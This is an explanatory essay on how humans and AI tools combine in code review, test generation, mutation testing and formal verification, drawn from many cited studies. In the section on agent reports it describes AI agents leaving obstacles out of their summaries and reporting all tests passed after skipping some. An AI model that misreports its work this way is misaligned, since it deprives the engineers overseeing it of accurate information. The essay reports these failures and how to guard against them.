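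Trusting the tool more would therefore have helped the radiologists, but if they had always followed it, they would only have matched its performance. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, found something similar in data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, did better alone than when paired with a person. When Kong and colleagues simulated people who gave GPT-4o's information the most useful weight, accuracy rose by only about 2.6 points. With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, it hardly rose at all.

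### Mistakes that do not coincide

A pair can benefit from disagreement only if its members make different mistakes. If an engineer and an AI reviewer miss the same bug, they will probably agree to ship the code. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures this with error correlation, the correlation between the person being wrong and the AI being wrong on the same case. It is 1 if they always fail together, 0 if their failures are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

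Campagner and colleagues reasonably recommend designing for errors that don't coincide, but their counts show that this isn't enough, because the expert also needs some way to tell who is wrong when they and the AI disagree. The error correlation works out at about 0.04 in the knee study, which failed to achieve synergy, and about 0.36 in the colorectal study, which achieved it. In the knee study, either the radiologist or the AI was initially right in 95 per cent of cases, which left a lot of room to improve on the AI's 80 per cent. But the radiologists ended up with the right answer in only 49 per cent of their disagreements with the AI, about the same as chance. In the colorectal study, the endoscopist or the AI was initially right in only 87 per cent of cases, which left less room for improvement, but the endoscopists settled 69 per cent of disagreements correctly.

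Language models may also offer less of this opportunity than one would hope. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting questions and social science predictions. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

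Byun and Wilder also explain why this matters to someone who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is, which is the usual position of a team with a new tool. If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's predictions have at least some known minimum connection with the truth, there is a cautious way of using them that is sure to help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, such a way exists only when

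*c* < *s* × *n*

Here *c* is the largest possible covariance (a measure of how much two quantities vary together) between the person's errors and the AI's, *s* is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. The better the expert, the smaller *n* is, so the AI has to be better or more independent before the expert can be sure of gaining from it.

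Positively correlated errors often come from shared evidence, and people may not notice that the evidence is shared. Suppose a comment in the online shop's code wrongly states that delivery never counts towards the €50 needed for a discount. An engineer reads the comment and leans towards approving the change. An AI reviewer reads the same comment and approves the change too. If the engineer treats this approval as independent confirmation, they count the comment twice, and may therefore give it more weight than an email from customer service that only they have seen.

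Kong and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and one's own. In their model, the person adds up the evidence on each side, including the AI's. If the person trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate once more than half of its evidence repeats what the person already had. Some distrust partly protects against this by giving the repeated evidence less weight. The level of trust that produces the best decisions can therefore differ from the level that would be right if all the AI's evidence were new.

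### What this implies for code review

Human and AI reviewers comment on different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10 per cent of their suggestions but raised many other issues, about 40 per cent of which were meaningful. When ChatGPT and Google's Gemini inspected user interfaces in *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), they together found fewer than half of the usability problems that human inspectors identified, but they also found others.

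Yang, He and Zhou (2026) found a much wider gap in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, which studied changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three current AI reviewers had access to the whole project but identified only 1.3 to 3.9 per cent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. The human reviewers often objected that an instruction was false, out of date or unnecessary, whereas the AI reviewers tended to comment on the file's structure. These files are written in ordinary language and have no tests, so the result may not carry over to code.

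Different comments from two reviewers are encouraging, but they don't show that the reviewers' errors have a low correlation. The reviewers can make entirely different suggestions about style and still miss the same serious bug.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment that suggests where an expert would catch what AI misses. Its test code contained planted bugs that break a convention of some professional field, such as an insurance calculation that divides by 365 days where the convention requires the actual number of days. The code looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the convention. AI reviewers caught some of these bugs every time and others never. In all five reviews of a faulty interest-rate calculation, the AI raised an unrelated concern and declared the method correct. A panel of models from three families showed the same spread, so adding models did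 not substitute for knowing the field. But the experiment had only five functions in each set, and a written specification could supply the knowledge an expert would.

This suggests that in code review, the AI should look for faults visible in the code while the engineer concentrates on what the code is supposed to do for the shop or the insurer. The engineer should also reach a verdict before reading the AI's report, because a person who starts from the report is likely to miss whatever the tool missed.

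In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 experienced developers to review small programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers who had the AI's review kept 89 per cent of the issues in it and looked mostly at the parts of the code it mentioned. They found half of the planted problems, which was more than the 42 per cent covered by the AI's review alone but the same share as developers found without it. They noticed more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not notice more of the serious ones. The study was small, and the model was GPT-4.

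*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study at OpenAI, came closer to a full comparison. It compared CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in AI-written code, with paid reviewers who typically had five years' experience of the programming language. The model caught substantially more planted bugs than the reviewers. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote reviews about as thorough as the model's own. They also deleted many of its false or petty complaints, and the pair made fewer of these than the model did alone. Whether that counts as synergy depends on how much harm false alarms do. CriticGPT is two years old and dealt only with short pieces of code.

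A single accuracy figure doesn't show this kind of trade-off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer catches 70 per cent of the faulty ones but also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. A human reviewer catches 60 per cent and flags 5 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can block a change, the team stops 44 faulty changes, compared with 35 for the AI alone, but also blocks about 138 sound changes, compared with 95. The pair makes fewer correct decisions overall than the AI alone. A company that handles payments might still accept 43 more false alarms to stop nine more faults, though a team that ships a photo filter might not.

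Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make a broader version of this objection. Synergy measures only relative accuracy, so a poor reviewer and a poor tool can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores the time and effort the improvement took. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers saved no time even when the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

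### What software studies have yet to measure

Some software research on people using AI doesn't test whether the combination outperforms either alone. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations and reports that developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 per cent of those from people. Acceptance rates like these don't show whether the developers were right. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compares students who used general AI assistants with students who used an AI tutor that recommends tests but doesn't write them. It may show which kind of help works better, but it can't show augmentation or synergy because it has no group working without AI and no AI working alone.

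None of these software studies recorded a reviewer's verdict on a change, the AI's verdict, and the same reviewer's final decision after seeing it. An experiment that did so would need current AI reviewers, engineers who know the product as well as they would at work, and changes whose faults the researchers already know, mixed with sound changes so that false alarms count too. Researchers could then compare how often engineers are right to overrule the AI (101) with how often they are wrong to do so (010).

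## What passing tests, generated tests and proofs show

Engineers need to know what an automated check establishes to judge when to overrule it. A passing test shows that the program gave the result the test's oracle expected for one input. It does not show whether the program works on other inputs or whether the expected result was correct.

Both can go wrong at once in the online shop, which wants 10 per cent off any order of €50 or more. Suppose an AI tool writes this Python function:

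```python
def final_price(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return order_total * 0.9
    return order_total
```

The comparison should be `>=` ("at least"), so a customer who spends exactly €50 pays €5 too much. The tool then reads its own function and writes two tests:

```python
def test_large_order():
    assert final_price(100) == 90

def test_order_at_the_limit():
    assert final_price(50) == 50
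```

Both tests pass. Together they run every line and take both branches of the `if`, so coverage is 100 per cent. The second test checks the boundary, but its expected value comes from the code and not from the shop's rule, under which the answer is €45. If someone later corrects the function, this test will fail, and whoever sees the failure may conclude that the correction broke something.

Tests can run all of the code in a real program and still miss a bug, even when every assertion is correct. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) describes a memory error in CGIF, a library that handles GIF images. According to Anthropic, tests could have run every line and branch of CGIF and still missed the error, because it appears only after a very specific sequence of operations.

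### What the expected answer rests on

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one. It sorted the studies by the source someone would point to when defending the verdict. The table adds what each source might look like for a €50 order in the shop.

| What the expected answer rests on | Example for a €50 order | Studies |
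|---|---|---|
| A written description of the intended behaviour | The requirement says "€50 or more" | 35 |
| The current code or its existing tests | The function returns €50 today | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Discounts like this usually include the threshold | 17 |
| Criteria a person supplies for the occasion | The shop's manager says it should cost €45 | 7 |
| A separate program that does the same job | The till in the shop's high-street branch charges €45 | 5 |
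| An earlier version of the program | Last year's version of the offer charged €45 | 2 |

Two assertions can look identical but take their expectations from different sources, so reading the test code may not be enough to show where an expectation came from. Knowing how the tool reached its verdict does not help much either, because running an assertion and asking a language model to judge the output both compare a result with an expectation that could come from almost any row of the table.

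Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle's source limits how far anyone should trust its verdict. Their argument is conceptual, since they did not compare error rates, and they accept that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested older program. Still, 42 of the 83 studies used no specification. An oracle that treats the current code as correct can detect later changes to the code but not bugs already in it.

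The expected output also seems to be the part of a test that models most often get wrong. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model write tests from descriptions of programming tasks. On all seven collections of tasks, roughly 80 per cent or more of the incorrect tests had the wrong expected output, and the rest failed because of the input. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes.

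### Generated tests that protect faults

Many AI tools write regression tests, which record a program's current behaviour so that later changes to it don't go unnoticed. These tests are useful if the program is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens when the program is wrong.

The researchers took 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They planted 60,780 small faults in the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the old code and the faulty new code, and had it write a test for the changed lines. It had up to six attempts to produce a passing test. The researchers ran each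 of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty code and the correct code, which the model had not been given, and sorted the tests by outcome.

| Type of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9–37.0% |

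In the shop example, the €100 test is weak and the €50 test is fault-enforcing. In an example from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise an error.

Existing tools would do worse than the table suggests, because they normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and so discard every test that reveals a fault. Of the tests that passed, which such a tool would have kept, between 11 and 29 per cent enforced the fault, depending on the project.

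Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later changes, reinserting the same fault into each new version of the code. At the end, 83 to 91 per cent of the tests still enforced their fault. Almost all the others had stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36 per cent of cases in SciPy, but in only 6 per cent in Qiskit and 8 per cent in pandas. When the researchers let up to 24 faults accumulate in one codebase, the generated tests still enforced 83 to 92 per cent of them.

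The persistence is not very surprising, because a test that copies a value from code keeps passing until someone changes that code, and the simulation had no customers to complain about the results. It does show that ordinary development rarely removes such tests by accident. The first set of figures is more worrying, although it comes from artificial faults and a single small model. A better model might notice more of the faults, but a tool that discards failing tests would then discard the tests that revealed them.

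A practical reason for discarding failing tests is that most of them don't reveal a bug. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a review of 178 publications by Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on real bugs in which the best model's tests exposed 8 out of 163. Only about one failing test in 135 revealed a bug, and few teams would investigate that many failures to find one. In Charoosaei and colleagues' data the rate was about one in nine, though every program in their experiment was faulty. If newer models continue to raise this rate, it will make more sense for a tool to show an engineer the tests that keep failing than to rewrite them until they pass.

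### When one model writes both the code and the tests

In the regression study, the researchers planted the faults. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) instead studied tests that models wrote for their own faulty code, using five models and three standard collections of programming tasks. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task, and for each task they kept the faulty solution whose fault was hardest to expose. The same model then wrote tests, either in the conversation where it had written the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description.

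Tests that the models wrote from the description alone detected about 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests they wrote after seeing the faulty code. All five models did worse after seeing the code, and asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not solve the problem. Giving them the description along with the code made almost no difference. Even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

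Coverage did not reveal this, because in nearly every set-up the tests ran more than 90 per cent of the lines, whether they found many faults or few. The tests written from descriptions often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, but detected it more often. This suggests that the tests written after the code reached the fault but expected the wrong result.

Tests written from the code can look like an independent check while repeating the code's mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose a model misreads "€50 or more" as "more than €50" one time in 20. If someone equally likely to misread the requirement writes the tests from it independently, both will make the mistake about one time in 400. If the tests come from the code, they may repeat the mistake whenever the model makes it, so the code and tests could both be wrong as often as one time in 20.

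A fresh conversation with the same model probably falls in between. The model no longer sees the faulty code, but it may misread an unclear sentence the same way twice. Even without seeing the code, the models in the experiment missed three-quarters of the faults, though the researchers had chosen hard-to-find faults and most of the models were small. Having a different model or a person write the expected values from the requirement should help more.

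Test-driven development, which long predates AI coding tools, provides some of this independence. The developer writes a test from the requirement, runs it to confirm that it fails, and only then writes the code. The initial failure shows that the test can fail. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, reports that agents told to work this way often write the code before the tests or skip checking that the test fails. Better instructions reduced these lapses, but some still occurred in every session.

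*ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026), an essay on a programming blog, argues that tests written by a language model tell us very little unless a person engages with them. It points out that someone who never reads the code can't be sure the "tests" have anything to do with the system. This is too strong as a general claim, since tests written from a description found a quarter of some difficult faults without anyone reading the tests. But the essay raises a fair question about how anyone could find out whether a set of tests can detect a mistake.

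### Testing the tests with planted faults

Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests can detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant, and otherwise it survives.

Suppose the shop has corrected its function to use `>=` and has two tests. One checks that a €100 order costs €90, and the other checks that a €20 order costs €20. These tests cover every line and both branches. The table shows the prices that six mutants would produce.

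| Planted fault | €100 order | €20 order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `< 50` | €100 | €18 | Killed |
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | €80 | €20 | Killed |
| The last line returns 0 | €90 | €0 | Killed |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | €90 | €20 | Survives |
| `>= 50` becomes `>= 51` | €90 | €20 | Survives |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 49.99` | €90 | €20 | Survives |

The last mutant isn't really faulty. Prices come in whole cents, so "more than €49.99" and "at least €50" mean the same thing, and no test could tell the two programs apart. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count:

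mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 3 ÷ (6 − 1) = 60 per cent

Coverage has been 100 per cent from the start, but two mutants still survive because no test uses an order near €50. A third test, asserting that a €50 order costs €45, kills both and raises the mutation score to 100 per cent.

A language model can also use surviving mutants as targets for its next tests. Chu and colleagues describe a system, MuTAP, that does this. Its tests detected 1,623 of 1,710 faulty programs written by students, compared with 1,155 for Pynguin, an older test generator that does not use a language model.

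Equivalent mutants are easy to spot in four lines of code but not in a large program, and no general procedure can identify them all. In the regression study, the projects' own tests killed 59 per cent of the usable mutants in SciPy, 54 per cent in Qiskit and only 16 per cent in pandas. For each surviving mutant, a model then made up to eight attempts to write a test that would kill it. It succeeded for 41 to 72 per cent of them, depending on the project, and the rest were either equivalent or too difficult for the model to kill.

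A more serious limitation is that mutation testing treats the current program as correct. The test for the original faulty function asserts that a €50 order costs €50. One possible mutant changes `>` to `>=` and happens to repair the function. The bad test fails on the repaired version, so the tool records a kill and the score goes up. Chu and colleagues cite research that found both coverage and mutation scores unreliable for judging tests a model had generated from buggy code.

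Mutants are also small edits to existing code, so none of them would represent a missing feature or a misunderstanding about delivery charges. A high mutation score shows that the tests are sensitive to changes in the program, but their expected values still have to come from a reliable source. Only 13 of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review used mutation testing to check whether an oracle catches faults, while 52 compared the oracle with a known one.

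### Proofs that a machine can check

A test checks a program on one input at a time, while a formal proof is a mathematical argument that the program has a stated property for every input the proof allows. If a proof checker, a small program that examines each step, accepts the proof, the property follows from the stated assumptions. This makes a machine-checked proof the strongest kind of automated check.

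Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news summary in Russian, explains that Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and then wrote proofs that the compiled programs met them. A separate checker, Rocq, verified the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions few testers would have tried.

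The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for anyone to review, but nobody needs to review them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. Engineers therefore have to trust the checker rather than Claude's reasoning. The checker is small and stays the same from one proof to the next.

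They also have to know what was proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as a normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. It holds for inputs under 64 MB, at 239 specified entry points, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The programs use a single thread, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several tasks run at once. Within those limits, the guarantee is far stronger than any amount of testing could give. But the shop's faulty discount function would also satisfy this property, because it can overcharge a customer by €5 and still exit normally.

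A more specific property might not help. If someone specified that every order *above* €50 costs 90 per cent of its total and every other order costs the full amount, the faulty function would meet the specification and a checker would accept the proof. A proof covers every input, while tests try only some, but it moves the oracle problem into the specification rather than solving it.

Kleppmann, who favours formal verification, expects the difficulty to shift to defining the specification correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They also favour formal verification and work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with these things, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but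 warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A release report that contains only those two words omits the specification, models and assumptions behind the proof, which are what an engineer most needs to read.

AI can write both specifications and proofs, but the online essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* argues that it tends to state obvious properties and miss subtle ones, such as those that would catch errors that emerge only after several steps. An experiment at Anthropic, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), gives some idea of how much it helps to have the right property. The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs, cases in which a program breaks a rule it should obey, and asked Claude Mythos 5 to find them. They sometimes told it the rule and sometimes left it to work the rule out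 from the code.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Writing an informal proof of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The proofs in this experiment were ordinary reasoning that no checker verified, so the result is about finding bugs, not guaranteeing their absence. It also overstates how well people can supply the rules, because the people in the experiment already knew which rule each bug broke. An engineer with a new program has to think of the rule before anyone has found the bug.

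Models are getting better at inferring the rule. When they reviewed code without being given the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of this, because the newest models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But Mythos 5.2 also found 5 of the 9 bugs that no model recalled, while Opus 4.5 found 1.

The engineer's job is therefore to decide whether the property is the one the product needs, and whether the assumptions match the conditions in which customers will use the product. A model can suggest properties, perhaps including some the engineer would have missed.

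### What an agent leaves out of its report

The person who approves a release often sees an agent's summary of the tests and proofs instead of the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

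A test report can be accurate about the tests that ran but still be misleading if it omits skipped tests. For example, if the shop's tests of complete orders need a file of delivery rates and the file is missing, an agent might skip those tests and report that all tests passed. The engineer can guard against this by taking the results directly from the test runner, which records how many tests ran, failed or never started. A release gate can check these records automatically and block a change if tests that ran last week did not run today.

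## AI code reviewers, false alarms and ignored warnings

An AI code reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on whatever looks like a problem. It can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a missing permission check, but it also flags code that is fine. Engineers who see too many of these false alarms may stop reading the comments, including the correct ones.

### From a code change to a comment

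CodeRabbit was the most installed code review app on GitHub in March 2026. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it first copies the project and maps how its parts depend on each other. It then gathers the output of more than 25 conventional analysis tools, the team's settings, past problem reports and corrections developers have given it. The language model uses all this along with the changed lines, and can search the web for documentation.

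The model then drafts comments. For the online shop's discount, it might write that `order_total > 50` leaves out an order of exactly €50. It can only identify this as an error if the material includes the shop's rule.

Some tools filter their draft comments before posting them. The filter in *OpenCodeReview* (2026) discards a draft only if the changed lines directly contradict it. For example, it removes a warning about a missing check for an empty basket if the changed lines contain that check. It keeps drafts about code elsewhere in the project, because the changed lines can't disprove them. The tool posts the remaining comments beside the relevant lines, and the developer can fix the code, reply or do nothing.

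### Why most warnings can be false

Precision is the share of a tool's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real defects that it reports. A tool that posts every warning it drafts will usually have higher recall and lower precision than one that posts only warnings backed by strong evidence.

Precision also depends on how common defects are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, and a reviewer flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the clean changes. It flags 40 faulty changes and 95 clean ones, so only about 30 per cent of its 135 warnings are correct.

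In general, if *d* is the share of changes with a defect, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of clean changes that the tool wrongly flags:

precision = *r* × *d* ÷ (*r* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*))

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Recall | Clean changes flagged | True warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
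| 50 | 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Catching every defect would barely improve precision, but cutting false flags to 1 per cent would raise it to 81 per cent. The last row implies that as a team's code improves, its AI reviewer will seem to get worse, even though the tool hasn't changed.

Even the noisy reviewer provides useful information when it posts nothing. Of the 865 changes it doesn't flag, only 10 (1.2 per cent) are faulty, compared with 5 per cent of all changes.

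Real tools show the same trade-off between precision and recall. *OpenCodeReview* compared 12 set-ups on code changes with 1,505 reference comments. Its own set-ups found 12 to 20 per cent of the reference comments, and 25 to 38 per cent of the comments they posted matched one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 23 to 29 per cent with two of its models, but only 7 to 8 per cent of its comments matched. These precision figures are probably too low, since a comment can be right without matching a reference comment. The comparison also comes from the makers of one of the tools.

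Which tool is best depends on how a team weighs the two measures. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranked 15 tools, and 10 of them reached the top five under at least one weighting.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three recent Anthropic models on 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests, and 35 as correct.

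Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. It had the original problem report and the whole project, and could write and run its own tests, but had no internet access.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
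| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

The reviewers caught more wrong patches at higher effort, but even at the best setting they accepted 45 per cent of them. Opus did almost as well at medium effort as at high, accepting 26 wrong patches. Some reviews at low effort involved hardly any checking. Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of those were wrong.

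Opus remembered many of the official fixes. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced about two-thirds of the official fix lines that weren't in the reports. This memory did not appear to make it a better judge of patches. Reviews that drew on it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%), while the others accepted 54 of 117 (46%), though the patches in the first group may have been harder.

The 45 per cent figure probably makes AI reviewers look worse than they are on everyday bugs, because these patches had already passed one set of tests. Some of the "wrong" patches may also be acceptable. Another copy of Opus compared the stricter tests with the problem reports and judged that, for 32 of the 55, the report did not require what the test checked. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer as a release gate, so their conclusion that no setting makes a strong gate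 runs against their commercial interest.

At high effort, Opus caught 55 per cent of the wrong patches and rejected about 6 per cent of the correct ones. By the base-rate formula, if 50 of 1,000 changes had defects this subtle, it would flag about 27 faulty changes and 54 clean ones, so about a third of its warnings would be right. This estimate is rough because two false alarms in 35 reviews is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent. Across that range, the share of correct warnings would fall from about 64 to 13 per cent.

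Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, used real bugs instead. They traced known defects in open-source Python projects back to the changes that introduced them, then had AI tools review those changes. The best systems found about a third of the 174 defects. When the two strongest models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, criticised and revised their own reviews, they found nearly half of the high-severity defects and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Both models were well behind the best available by November 2026, so the one-third figure is probably out of date.

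Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide whether to accept a change. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because it has no human reviewers for comparison. The projects had also accepted all 174 changes, so any review the changes received had failed to stop the defects. Finding a third of those missed defects would be useful.

### When a review makes correct code worse

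Some AI reviewers also rewrite the code, so a false alarm can lead them to break correct code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5, write programs for 116 programming-contest problems. A model that could not run the code then reviewed each program and returned it unchanged or corrected.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Share correct, before and after |
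|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 72% → 90% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 72% → 84% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91% → 91% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91% → 83% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it broke more than four programs for every one it fixed. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding a median with a more elaborate one that failed.

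Codex was the weaker programmer, but base rates also matter here, because a reviewer that is very useful on poor code can be almost useless when most of the code is already correct. Claude fixed 79 per cent of Codex's wrong programs and broke 6 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, it would have fixed about 8 of its own 10 wrong programs and broken about 6 of its correct ones.

The experiment used self-contained puzzles and models that are no longer the newest. A team that reran its tests after each rewrite would catch many of the broken programs. At least one "fix" only removed stray formatting that had stopped a program from running. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to have an AI reviewer propose changes to working code rather than make them unasked.

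An AI reviewer can also praise a defect. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, the study of instruction files for coding agents, a human reviewer objected that one file referred to a nonexistent folder, while an AI reviewer listed the folder structure among the file's strengths. Mistakes like this can lead engineers to accept bad work, a separate risk from ignoring good warnings because of false alarms.

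### How engineers learn to skip warnings

An engineer who dismissed all 135 warnings from the noisy reviewer without reading them would be right 95 times. Little would prompt the engineer to stop, because the 40 real defects would surface weeks later, if at all, and perhaps in someone else's work.

Reading the warnings can still be worth the time. If each takes ten minutes to check, all 135 take about 22 hours, or 34 minutes for every defect found. A serious defect in the shop's checkout would do far more harm than losing 34 minutes. Skipping the warnings is understandable, but it would be under-reliance on the tool.

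Google faced this problem with static analysis long before AI reviewers. *Tricorder* (2015), by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes Google's platform for showing developers warnings from many analysis tools, which had been hard to fit into everyday work. Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google* says each warning has a "Not useful" button. The team behind a check reviews the complaints, then improves or removes the check if it isn't helping.

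Google also set limits on "effective false positives", which are warnings that a developer sees but does not act on. According to *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google*, a check that appears during code review should produce less than 10 per cent effective false positives, and a check that stops the code from compiling should produce none. A warning about a real fault counts as an effective false positive if the developer did not understand it and so left the code alone, but a mistaken warning that prompts someone to make the code clearer does not.

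This is a demanding standard for an AI reviewer. In the example with 50 faulty changes, a tool that caught 40 of them could raise at most four false alarms and stay within the 10 per cent limit, even if developers acted on every true warning. It would have to flag less than 0.5 per cent of clean changes, whereas Opus rejected about 6 per cent of the correct patches in Shen and colleagues' test.

Static analysis also makes the standard easier to enforce. Each check looks for one kind of problem, so a team can remove a bad check and keep the rest. An AI reviewer has no separate checks to remove, so teams have to steer it less directly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of developers gave their AI reviewer instructions specific to the project or team, and 46 per cent gave it access to further code or documentation. Developers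 often complained about how it presented its comments, which 53 per cent found too long or complicated and 39 per cent found too numerous.

### What developers do with AI comments

Lin and colleagues examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to in 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4 per cent, discussed 7.3 per cent with colleagues and rejected 56.3 per cent. The table breaks down the rejections.

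| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

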